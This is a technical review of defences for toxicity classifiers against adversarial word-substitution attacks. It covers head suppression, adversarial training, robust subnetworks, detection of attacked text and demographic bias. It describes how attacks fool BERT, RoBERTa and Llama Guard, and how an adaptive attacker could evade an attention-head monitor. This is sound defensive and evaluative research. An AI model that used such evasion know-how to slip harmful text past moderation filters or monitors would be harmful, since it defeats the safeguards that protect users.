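Moving the intact classifier's threshold is the control that takes the least compute, since it needs only the logits. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, one would raise the threshold until toxic recall on unaltered comments fell to the 21% or so that it has with two heads off, then measure what share of the attacked harmless comments are classified as harmless again. If that share is close to 97%, operators could get about the same result by raising the threshold, without searching through 144 heads. If it is much lower, suppressing the heads contributes something that the threshold can't. A fuller test would plot the harmless comments regained against the toxic recall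 lost at every threshold. Head suppression gives a single point on the same plot, and it is useful only if that point lies above the curve.

Raising the threshold recovers no toxic comments, and the estimated recovery from suppression on Jigsaw is also close to zero, at −0.1 and 0.3 points.

A second version of this control keeps the threshold but replaces the head's output with the least damaging constant instead of zero, as Li and Janson did. One could fit the constant on unaltered comments and test it on the attacked pool. If the recovery disappeared, most of it would have come from the shift that zeroing introduces.

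For ToxiGen, the more informative control is to zero other heads. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers away from their usual inputs. In that study, the reduced models needed more components to keep working well with zeroing than with mean ablation. The control heads should therefore come from the same layers as the suppressed ones, so that the disturbance passes through the same number of later layers. The top two heads of BERT's ToxiGen classifier are L9H5 and L11H3. Each of those layers has 11 other heads, which gives 121 other pairs, few enough to test them all. The accuracy recovered by zeroing a typical pair, measured separately for toxic and harmless statements, would estimate the effect of disturbance alone. Only recovery beyond that estimate could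 count as specific to the chosen heads.

The split-sample test in the paper does not rule out that a head merely shifts the threshold. Such a head would also pass the test, since the shift applies to every text.

Both controls require results by class, as in Zhu and colleagues' report. They give the share of altered toxic texts that a classifier misses, the share of altered harmless texts that it wrongly flags, and the balanced accuracy over both. On Jigsaw comments altered to fool other models, the original Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the toxic ones and flagged only 3.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, a moderation tool that ran on GPT-3.5 in this test, missed 8.9% and flagged 60.3%. Either system could have the higher overall accuracy, depending on the proportion of toxic comments in the test set.

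The same layout shows when a defence reduces one type of error but increases the other. When Zhu and colleagues retrained Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on altered toxic comments, it missed 23.3% of such comments, down from 54.3%, but flagged 23.0% of altered harmless comments, up from 1.6%. Retraining on a balanced mix that also included altered harmless comments reduced the false alarms to 4.0%, and the classifier still missed 22.9% of the altered toxic comments. Balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.9% after the first retraining and to 86.6% after the second.

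## Whether suppressing heads makes a classifier robust

A robust classifier still labels a text correctly after the most damaging edit that an attacker may make. Let $A(x)$ be the set of texts that an attacker may submit in place of $x$, for instance every version that changes a few words and keeps the meaning. The robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ on $n$ texts is

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x') = y_i\bigr]$$

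The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a text counts as 0 if even one edit succeeds. The minimum depends on $f$, so changing the classifier can also change which edit is worst.

Researchers cannot try every member of $A(x)$, so they run an attack, which searches for a damaging edit but may miss it. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. Low accuracy proves that a classifier is not robust, but a classifier that is not robust can still score high if the search is weak.

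The search can also target the wrong model. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguish static from targeted evaluations. In a static evaluation, researchers attack the original model once and test every later model on the same altered texts. In a targeted evaluation, they attack each model afresh. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Papers on defences have often omitted which kind they used, and Si and colleagues had to email some of the researchers to find out.

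Accuracy on the attacked pools after suppression is a static result, because the attack that produced them targeted the intact classifier.

### The split-sample test

Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the top head on one half of each pool and zeroed it on the other. Accuracy on the held-out half differed from accuracy on the whole pool by 0.36 points for BERT and 0.97 for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, and by 0.69 and 0.40 on ToxiGen. The whole pool includes the held-out half, so the gap between the two halves is about twice as large, but still under 2 points. That is as close as anyone could expect, because RoBERTa's held-out half has 1,208 comments, and chance alone would typically move an accuracy near 71% by about 1.3 points.

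Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads are stable properties of the model. The test supports generalising to more texts from the same attack, but it doesn't cover attacks run after the heads are suppressed.

### Suppression against two kinds of retraining

The revised paper compares suppression with two defences that retrain the classifier. All three address the intact model's failure on altered text, but they differ in what they change.

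Suppression here means zeroing the top two vulnerable heads, which on Jigsaw are L9H5 and L8H8 in BERT, and L6H1 and L5H2 in RoBERTa.

Adversarial training with the fast gradient method (FGM) shifts the vectors that the classifier reads during training. If $e$ stands for the token vectors of a training text, the method computes the gradient of the loss and takes a single step along it:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_e L(e, y)}{\lVert \nabla_e L(e, y)\rVert}$$

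The classifier then learns to give the right label at $e + r$ as well as at $e$. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real words, so the method doesn't require a search for substitutes and adds little computation beyond an extra pass through the network. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set $\varepsilon$ to 1.0 and trained for ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

Data augmentation adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training set. In this study, the training set had one altered text for every three unaltered ones, and training again lasted ten epochs.

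| Classifier | Method | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy on attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | None | 94.88% | 0.00% |
| | Two heads off | 94.71% | **66.00%** |
| | FGM | 94.96% | 42.74% |
| | Augmentation | 88.74% | 65.81% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | None | 94.45% | 0.00% |
| | Two heads off | 93.89% | **73.14%** |
| | FGM | 94.89% | 69.01% |
| | Augmentation | 83.56% | 59.09% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | None | 82.33% | 0.20% |
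| | Two heads off | 81.36% | 29.10% |
| | FGM | 83.16% | 34.96% |
| | Augmentation | 82.87% | **45.31%** |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | None | 86.24% | 0.00% |
| | Two heads off | 85.52% | 29.78% |
| | FGM | 86.90% | 38.67% |
| | Augmentation | 86.48% | **58.89%** |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that suppressing heads is the best defence on Jigsaw, while augmentation is the best on ToxiGen. They attribute this to the difference between a single bottleneck head and a distributed circuit.

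The attacked accuracies in the table imply how many texts were tested. Each matches a whole number out of 503 for BERT on Jigsaw, 242 for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, 512 for BERT on ToxiGen and 450 for RoBERTa on ToxiGen. Each total is a tenth of the corresponding stored pool. All the methods therefore seem to have been tested on the same stored texts, which were made to fool the intact classifier. The paper reports no attack on a suppressed or retrained model.

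The counts also weaken the evidence that suppression does better on attacked Jigsaw comments. For BERT, suppression got 332 right and augmentation 331. For RoBERTa, suppression got 177 right and FGM 167, which is about the gap that chance would produce in a sample of 242. On attacked ToxiGen texts, augmentation got 232 right to suppression's 149 for BERT, and 265 to 134 for RoBERTa. Those gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

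Suppression's advantage on Jigsaw is that it reduces accuracy on unaltered text only slightly. Augmentation lowered BERT's accuracy there by 6.1 points and RoBERTa's by 10.9, to below the 92.1% that a program would score by never flagging anything. The augmented RoBERTa mislabelled 16.4% of ordinary comments. Missed toxic comments can account for at most 7.9 points of that, so it must have flagged at least 9% of harmless comments, against about 3% for the intact model. Suppression has the opposite effect on RoBERTa, moving it towards flagging almost nothing. Two classifiers can therefore have similar total accuracy on attacked text even if one flags too many comments and the other too few. Nearly all the additional comments that suppression classifies correctly on Jigsaw are harmless, so augmentation might catch more disguised abuse even where its total accuracy is lower. Checking this would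 require separate results for toxic and harmless comments.

### The collapse of FGM on Jigsaw

FGM's results on Jigsaw depended heavily on when training stopped. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 30.8% after the first epoch to 42.7% after the third. It then fell to 10.9% and 6.0% after the next two epochs and was between 11% and 20% for the rest. RoBERTa reached 69.0% after one epoch, dropped to 12.4% after the second and never got above 32% again. Accuracy on unaltered comments stayed between about 93% and 95% throughout.

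The table above reports each of the four classifiers at the epoch where it scored highest on the attacked texts used for the comparison. Choosing a stopping point on the test data inflates the result. The effect is probably small on ToxiGen, since BERT's scores range only from 31% to 35%. It is large on Jigsaw, where FGM would have come last by a wide margin for both models if Furniturewala and Zubiaga had reported the final epoch. A fair comparison would choose the epoch using a separate set of attacked texts.

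Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the bottleneck heads. In their account, L9H5 and L6H1 make the loss change very steeply in some directions, so the gradient that FGM follows runs mostly through these heads. Training then makes the model rely on them more, until it settles into a brittle state. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not test this explanation directly. One could measure what share of the gradient passes through each head at each epoch, or repeat FGM training with the bottleneck head held at zero from the start. If the collapse still happened without the head, the explanation would be wrong.

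In the collapse, the BERT classifier went back to calling many altered harmless comments toxic. Only about 55 of its 503 comments are toxic, based on the earlier estimate of 11% for the pool. The classifier got 215 comments right at its best epoch, so at least roughly 160 of those were harmless. An epoch later it got only 55 right in total. A general shift toward labeling comments toxic could cause this without any change in what L9H5 does, and it would barely affect accuracy on unaltered comments. Another possible cause is a failure known from image classifiers, in which a model trained on single-step perturbations learns to resist only those and loses its resistance to longer searches. The absence of a similar collapse on ToxiGen would still need an explanation.

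### Why a changed model does well on old attacks

Si and colleagues measured how much a static evaluation can overstate a model's robustness. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms until the prediction changes. They stored the altered reviews and fine-tuned the same models again on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then tested the new copies on both the stored reviews and a fresh attack.

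| Classifier | Unaltered reviews | Stored attack | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 97.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT, second seed | 96.7% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| BERT, third seed | 97.1% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| RoBERTa, original | 97.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| RoBERTa, second seed | 97.5% | 77.5% | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa, third seed | 97.3% | 76.6% | 2.9% |

Changing the random seed is not a defence, but it raised accuracy on the stored attack by more than 70 points while leaving the models as easy to fool as before under a fresh attack. On SST-2, a second dataset with shorter film reviews, the gain for BERT was about 40 points and also disappeared under a fresh attack. Si and colleagues conclude that an attack finds weaknesses specific to one model, so the stored texts cannot fully reveal another model's weaknesses.

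The tasks and the attack are different here, so the size of the gain may not be the same for toxicity. The toxicity study's results for Llama Guard 2 are also evidence of the same effect. Even on ToxiGen, where attacks transferred best, only 14.6% of the texts that had fooled BERT changed Llama Guard 2's verdict from correct to incorrect. Among toxic statements, the share was higher, at 42.2% for texts that had fooled BERT and 30.8% for those that had fooled RoBERTa.

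Even this transfer may partly be ordinary noise from rewording. Llama Guard 2's accuracy on the BERT texts fell 7.9 points after the alteration, from 68.5% to 60.6%. If 14.6% of the texts went from right to wrong, about 6.7% must have gone from wrong to right.

Without any defence, Llama Guard 2 correctly labels 60.6% of the attacked ToxiGen texts in BERT's pool, compared with 45.3% for augmentation and 29.1% for suppression. On RoBERTa's pool it scores 63.6%, again higher than every method in the comparison. Llama Guard 2 is the most robust model in the study when tested on stored attacks, but the direct attack on it succeeded about four times in five.

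A BERT with two attention heads suppressed shares nearly all its weights with the intact BERT, so stored attacks on the intact BERT should transfer to it much better than to Llama Guard 2 or to a BERT retrained with a new seed. A high robustness score on those attacks is therefore harder to achieve with the suppressed BERT than with the other two models, though how much harder is unknown.

Retraining deserves the same suspicion, because Si and colleagues found that models trained with augmentation also did well on stored attacks but much worse on fresh ones. Under a fresh TextFooler attack on IMDB, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy only from 1.6% to 3.1%. It helped more on news articles, where it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 25.5% to 44.6%. The 45.3% and 58.9% for augmentation on ToxiGen could therefore fall slightly or almost to zero under a fresh attack.

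Some defences do hold up better. Si and colleagues combined augmentation with mixup, which trains the model on blends of two texts:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the texts' internal vectors, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blends cover regions between the training examples that no list of altered texts could. With one version of the method, RoBERTa's accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack on IMDB rose from 6.4% to 51.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 0.4 points. BERT gained much less, reaching 17.4% at best.

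### What the argument for suppression needs

The case for suppression as a defence rests on three premises:

1. The attack works through the vulnerable head.
2. Setting the head to zero blocks that effect.
3. No other permitted edit fools the classifier once the head is off.

The evidence that the attack works through the head is indirect, since head B in the invented classifier would pass the same zeroing test.

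The stored pools partly show whether zeroing heads blocks the effect. With two heads off, about a third of BERT's attacked Jigsaw comments and about 70% of both models' ToxiGen texts stay mislabelled. Some of these were already mislabelled before anyone altered them. The rest contain edits that were optimised against a different network but still work on this one, perhaps because other components make up for the missing heads.

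The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other edit works, which is close to the definition of robustness itself. Even if an attack on the intact BERT ran entirely through L9H5, an attacker could still target 142 other heads and twelve feed-forward networks in the suppressed BERT. The attack follows the gradient, which runs through the remaining components when L9H5 is set to zero. The original search didn't need a second route while the first one worked, so its results don't show whether a second route exists.

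Testing whether suppressing heads makes a classifier robust requires an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence. The attack is restricted only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker may know and change.

Experience with image classifiers shows why researchers insist on this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most of the defended models were then no better than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques, carefully tailored to each defence. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive evaluation, but often one borrowed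 from an attack on an earlier defence.

Head suppression should be among the easier defences to test. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the complete defended model directly whenever one can compute gradients through it, which is still possible with two heads set to zero. The adaptive attack is the original PGD BERT-Attack, run with those heads switched off. It would take about as much compute as the first attack, which ran for ten iterations.

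The baseline would no longer be zero. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack's success rate. By that measure, the intact BERT scores 32.1% on Jigsaw and 30.9% on ToxiGen, and the intact RoBERTa scores 67.4% and 39.2%. Suppression would improve robustness if the suppressed model scored clearly above these figures when the same attack was run against it on all 7,400 texts.

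On Jigsaw, even high accuracy under attack would not show that a classifier is robust, because a program that never flags anything would keep its 92.1% accuracy under any attack. Recall on toxic comments under attack is a more useful measure. The estimates of the pools' make-up imply that the intact classifiers still caught only 6% or 7% of toxic Jigsaw comments after the attack, which leaves room for improvement. But an attacker can always leave a comment unaltered, so recall under attack cannot exceed ordinary recall, which suppression cuts to about 38% in BERT and 21% in RoBERTa.

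The strength of the attack also matters. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that accuracy depends on how many times the attacker may query the model, and that text classification had no established protocol when the paper appeared. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. For the suppressed classifiers, that would mean using both the new attack and the old stored texts, since some of those texts still work.

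Stored attacks do represent one realistic attacker, someone who prepares texts against a public copy of the classifier and cannot observe the version in use. An operator who secretly zeroed two heads would stop some of those texts. Fine-tuning a private copy with another seed might stop more, judging by the results on film reviews, and it would not reduce toxic recall.

### Subnetworks that researchers trained to resist attack

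Removing parts of a network can make it more robust when the choice of parts takes fresh attacks into account. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched BERT for such subnetworks. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains smaller ones that can learn a task equally well on their own. They gave every weight in the attention heads and feed-forward networks a mask $m$, which training pushes towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep), and minimised

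$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta;\, m \odot \theta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(m)$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights of the fine-tuned model, $\delta$ is a small shift of the token vectors, and $\mathcal{R}(m)$ penalises keeping too many weights. The important difference from head suppression is the maximum inside the bracket, which requires a search for a new shift $\delta$ that hurts the masked network each time the mask changes. Furniturewala and Zubiaga instead rank heads by the loss on fixed texts that were the worst case only for the full network.

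After finding the mask, Zheng and colleagues reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned the subnetwork normally. They ran new attacks on each finished model and included a control with weights removed at random.

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) removed whole attention heads and neurons, which brings the method closer to head suppression. They gave each head and neuron a learnable importance coefficient and trained the coefficients together with the model under an adversarial loss. The ranking of heads and neurons stabilized within 0.15 to 0.3 of an epoch, so they stopped there, removed a sixth of the heads (24 of 144) and 20% to 40% of the neurons, and fine-tuned the rest normally. Training ran 7 to 13 times as fast as ordinary PGD adversarial training.

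Both studies used BERT-base. The table gives accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and news topics (AG News).

| Study and dataset | Ordinary BERT | Random removal | Robust subnetwork | Change on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, IMDB | 12.2% | 7.4% | 55.6% | −0.3 points |
| Zheng and colleagues, AG News | 14.9% | 6.3% | 28.5% | +0.2 points |
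| Zheng and colleagues, SST-2 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 26.7% | −1.1 points |
| Xi and colleagues, IMDB | 11.8% | 6.2% | 63.8% | −0.3 points |
| Xi and colleagues, AG News | 28.6% | 19.4% | 41.0% | −0.2 points |
| Xi and colleagues, SST-2 | 17.9% | 9.1% | 28.8% | +0.6 points |

Random removal made BERT less robust in every case, so the gains do not come simply from making the network smaller or different. They also depended on the adversarial loss. When Xi and colleagues left it out of the search, accuracy under attack on IMDB fell from 63.8% to 6.4%.

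These results partly support the idea behind vulnerable heads. Zheng and colleagues conclude that some of BERT's weights add nothing to accuracy and may harm robustness. But heads may matter less than neurons. Xi and colleagues normally let the number of removed components vary between layers. When they instead removed an equal share of heads from every layer, accuracy under attack on IMDB fell to 56.0%, compared with 35.4% when they did the same with neurons.

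Ordinary BERT's baseline on AG News is 14.9% in one study and 28.6% in the other, so only comparisons within a study are safe. Zheng and colleagues tried several sizes of subnetwork and reported the most robust. Both studies used standard attacks on sentiment, news and similar tasks, so how such a subnetwork would do on toxic comments is an open question.

### Detecting attacked text from attention heads

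Attention heads can also help detect an attacked text, so that a moderator can review it instead of trusting the label. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) look for the heads a model needs to classify each text. They freeze the model, attach a gate between 0 and 1 to each head, and adjust the gates for ten steps to preserve the model's original label, whether or not it is correct. They then keep the heads whose gates rise fastest. For most texts, 20 to 40 of BERT's 144 heads are enough.

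A small separate network then classifies the text as authentic or altered, using three inputs. The first is the gate values. The second is how the answer changes when the active heads in the middle third of the layers are switched off and the inactive ones are switched on. The third is the set of answers from extra classifiers, one attached to each layer.

Biju and colleagues trained and tested the detector on ten language tasks with 5,686 altered texts from eleven types of attack. Its accuracy ranged from 72.6% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 91.8% for classifying news by topic. On average, this was 7.45 percentage points above the best earlier method for each task. Used alone, the gate values were the most useful evidence. Accuracy fell on types of attack that were not in the training data. On SST-2, a detector trained on three-quarters of the attack types identified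 texts from the remaining types with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for one trained on a quarter of the types.

Biju and colleagues expected the model's answers for altered texts to be fragile, because an attack relies on the exact parameters of the model it targets. They found that flipping heads in the middle layers changed the model's answer more often for altered texts than for authentic ones. They had not selected those heads for any link to the attack, so some of the recovery from zeroing a vulnerable head could likewise come from disturbing the network at a sensitive depth. However, flipping many heads at once is a much larger change than zeroing one or two.

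Furniturewala and Zubiaga list a related idea as future work: monitoring the vulnerable heads while the classifier runs and flagging unusual behavior. This would avoid the loss of toxic recall, since the heads would stay on. It would also take less computation than the method of Biju and colleagues, which adjusts the gates separately for every text. But an attacker who knows about the monitor can search for an edit that fools the classifier while keeping those heads' behavior normal. Tramèr and colleagues defeated several detectors of altered images this way, by making the altered image match the internal features of a genuine one. Words can't be adjusted as finely as pixels, so this attack may be harder with comments.

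## How attacks and suppression affect different demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also break their results down by the demographic group that a text mentions, which is not necessarily the writer's own group. In the September 2025 version, they conclude that adversarial vulnerabilities disproportionately affect certain groups. Their evidence is how much accuracy the classifier regains on attacked texts mentioning each group when they switch off a head. This doesn't measure how easily an attack fools the classifier on texts that mention a group, or how often the classifier errs on unaltered texts that mention the group.

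### Three kinds of gap

An error gap is a difference between groups in how often the classifier $f$ is wrong about unaltered text. For group $g$ and true label $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), the rate to compare is

$$e_{g,y} = P\bigl(f(x) \neq y \mid g, y\bigr)$$

Separating the labels matters because false positives silence people who mention a group, while false negatives leave abuse of that group online. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır et al., 2022) lists the usual fairness criteria, including equality of opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate for every group, and equalized odds, which also requires the same false positive rate. A classifier whose error rates for each label are the same across groups therefore satisfies equalized odds.

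An attack gap is a difference in how often an attack succeeds. If $x'$ is the altered version of $x$,

$$s_{g,y} = P\bigl(f(x') \neq y \mid f(x) = y,\, g, y\bigr)$$

The condition $f(x) = y$ leaves out texts that the classifier misclassified before the attack. Without it, a group with a high error rate would seem easy to attack even if the attack did nothing.

A benefit gap is a difference in how much a defence helps. Let $R_{g,y}(f)$ be the share of a group's texts that $f$ still labels correctly under a fresh attack, which equals $(1-e_{g,y})(1-s_{g,y})$ if the attacker gives up on texts that $f$ already misreads. For the suppressed classifier $f_S$, the benefit is

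$$b_{g,y} = R_{g,y}(f_S) - R_{g,y}(f)$$

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report recovery, the share of the attacked pool that suppression corrects, with both labels combined and the attack aimed at the intact classifier. Ranking groups by recovery can be misleading because it doesn't account for how many of each group's texts are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains 20 of every 100 texts about group A and 80 of every 100 about group B, and suppression corrects 90% of A's and 50% of B's. A has the higher recovery, but suppression corrects more of B's texts (40, compared with 18 of A's). It leaves 2 of A's attacked texts and 40 of B's misclassified.

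### Harmless comments that mention a group

Researchers have studied the error gap much more than the other two. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They then tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* documents containing words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", which they assumed contained no hate speech. BERT labelled about 22% of the documents as hate speech.

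Identity-term bias comes largely from the training data. If an identity term appears mostly in toxic comments, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the term as a sign of toxicity. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) gives examples, including a BERT classifier that flagged "men and women are segregated in mosques."

Borkan and colleagues measure this kind of false alarm without choosing a threshold. Their metric, BPSN AUC, is how often a toxic text that doesn't mention a group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless text that does. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On template sentences containing "homosexual", an early version of Perspective API had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so the harmless sentence got the higher toxicity score more often than not. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, reached 0.91.

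The bias also appears in more recent classifiers trained on Civil Comments. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, compared 16 models, including several variants of BERT. All the models whose results they broke down by group were, on average, worse at separating harmless from toxic comments when the comments mentioned Black, homosexual, Muslim or white people.

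Classifiers can also miss hate speech against some groups more often than others. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) shows that classifiers trained on hate speech against one group often do poorly on hate speech against another, especially when the groups are defined by different traits, such as religion and gender.

Deleting identity terms is the simplest remedy, but it removes information the classifier needs. When Kennedy and colleagues tried it, accuracy on the *New York Times* documents rose from 77.8% to 89.8%, but recall of hateful Gab posts fell from 66.8% to 60.1%. They got a better balance by keeping the words and penalising the model for relying on them. For each identity term $w$, they estimated an importance $\phi(w)$, the average change in the hate score when they mask the word and vary the words around it. They added $\alpha\,\phi(w)^2$ to the training loss.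 With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the news documents was 90.1% and recall was 69.4%, although precision fell from 69.9% to 64.3%.

This method requires a list of identity terms, and it can't correct a bias against a group that nobody put on the list.

### Training attention to spread out

In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) proposed EAR, a method that works through attention and needs no list of terms. They reasoned that a classifier overreacts to a word when the word's vector draws on too little of its context. EAR therefore rewards BERT during fine-tuning for spreading each token's attention over more of the text.

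In each layer, EAR averages the attention weights $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ over the 12 heads and applies a softmax to make them a probability distribution. It then computes the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more even:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

The average of $H_i$ over all tokens gives the layer's entropy $H^{\ell}$. Training minimises

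$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \gamma\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward.

The averaged weights already sum to one, so the extra softmax flattens them greatly. In a text of 20 tokens, $H_i$ is 2.95 when all the attention goes to one token and 3.00 when it is perfectly even. The reward therefore depends on small differences in $H_i$. Because it averages over heads, it can't be used to encourage or discourage attention in any particular head.

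Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on English and Italian tweets labelled for misogyny, and on English tweets about many groups. They measured bias on template sentences, half of them hateful. They measured ordinary performance on held-out tweets using F1, which combines precision and recall for the hateful class.

| Dataset | Method | BPSN AUC on templates | F1 on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
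| Misogyny, English | BERT | 66.62% | 70.21% |
| | Penalty on listed terms | 76.60% | 60.47% |
| | EAR | 75.18% | 70.83% |
| Misogyny, Italian | BERT | 47.54% | 83.56% |
| | Penalty on listed terms | 45.88% | 81.73% |
| | EAR | 48.65% | 84.68% |
| Many groups, English | BERT | 67.12% | 70.14% |
| | Penalty on listed terms | 55.58% | 86.24% |
| | EAR | 71.25% | 91.88% |

EAR reduced the bias on both English datasets without lowering F1. On the English misogyny data, the penalty on listed terms reduced bias slightly more but lowered F1 by nearly 10 points. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the penalty method's BPSN AUC fell to 67.38%, almost back to BERT's level. On the Italian data, every method did slightly worse than chance, so EAR's one-point gain has little practical value.

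The results on tweets about many groups are weaker than they look because 88% of those tweets are hateful. A program that labelled every tweet hateful would get an F1 of about 94%. On the balanced templates, the same program would get an F1 of 66.7% for the hateful class and 33.3% averaged over both classes. BERT with EAR got 67.5% and 40.1%, so at the usual threshold it apparently labelled nearly every template sentence hateful, even though it ranked the sentences better than before.

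Researchers have since questioned whether more even attention is fairer in general. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) changed the attention of BERT and RoBERTa after training by multiplying the scores inside each head's softmax by a factor $\beta$. Values below 1 spread the attention and values above 1 concentrate it. They chose the value that most improved fairness between genders while reducing performance on validation data by less than 3%.

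Spreading attention worked best in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were RoBERTa on the Twitter and Wikipedia data, where concentrating attention worked best, with $\beta$ at 4 and 9. Zayed and colleagues argue that a wider context helps only if it contains fewer stereotyped words than the narrow one. When they tested EAR on the same data, its fairness score fell in five of the six combinations, but by less than one standard deviation in three of those.

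The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zayed and colleagues used demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier flags template sentences before and after their gender words are swapped. A classifier can score perfectly on this measure and still misclassify both versions. Neither study attacked its classifiers. Spreading attention might make attacks that swap one word less effective, since no single word would matter as much, but that would need to be tested separately.

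### Recovery by group

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Furniturewala and Zubiaga found the head whose removal most improved accuracy on attacked texts about each group. On ToxiGen, zeroing the best head raised accuracy by 51.35% for texts about women and by 29.83% for texts about Muslims.

The revised version zeroes the same two heads for every group, which makes the groups easier to compare. On Jigsaw, BERT recovered 49.7 points on comments that mention Black people and 57.5 on those that mention white people. It recovered 81.8 points on comments that mention Buddhists, 90.0 on those that mention Hindus and 100 on those that mention people with an intellectual or learning disability, but several groups have fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, recovery was highest in both models for texts about Native Americans, at 40.6 points for BERT and 43.2 for RoBERTa. It was lowest for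 texts about Chinese people and people with disabilities, and the paper's conclusion gives 9.8 points for Chinese people.

None of these figures measures an attack gap. The pools hold only successful attacks, so each group starts near zero whether the attack succeeded on 10% of its texts or on all of them. Measuring the gap requires knowing how many of each group's texts the attack failed on. ToxiGen's demographic set has 940 texts overall, and the pools contain 717 for BERT and 674 for RoBERTa, so after the attack BERT misclassified 76% of the texts and RoBERTa 72%. Dividing each group's pool by its number of texts would give the same rate by group, although it would include texts that the classifier misclassified before the attack.

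### What the toxic share alone predicts

On Jigsaw, nearly all the comments that suppression corrects are harmless, so a group with a larger share of toxic comments will show less recovery even if the attack and the suppressed heads affect all groups equally.

The toxicity rates that Borkan and colleagues published for Civil Comments make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Let $t_g$ be the toxic share of comments that mention group $g$, and let $k_1$ and $k_0$ be the shares of toxic and harmless comments that end up in the pool. The toxic share of the group's pool is then

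$$r_g = \frac{t_g\,k_1}{t_g\,k_1 + (1-t_g)\,k_0}$$

For BERT, the estimated make-up of the main Jigsaw pool implies that $k_1$ is about 0.94 and $k_0$ about 0.66. If 284 of 1,000 comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, the pool would contain about 268 of the toxic comments and 471 of the 716 harmless ones. Suppression corrects 73.9% of the harmless comments in the pool, or 348, and essentially none of the toxic ones. The predicted recovery is therefore 348 out of 739, or 47%.

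The same calculation for other groups gives the following predictions. For RoBERTa, $k_1$ is about 0.93 and $k_0$ about 0.27.

| Comments that mention | Toxic share | Predicted recovery, BERT | Predicted recovery, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (all comments) | 8.00% | 66 points | 75 points |
| Women | 13.68% | 60 points | 63 points |
| Men | 15.03% | 59 points | 61 points |
| Transgender people | 21.29% | 53 points | 51 points |
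| Heterosexuality | 22.77% | 52 points | 49 points |
| Homosexuality | 28.38% | 47 points | 42 points |

The predictions for comments about women and comments about homosexuality differ by 13 points for BERT and 21 for RoBERTa, but the calculation assumes that the groups differ only in how many of their comments are toxic.

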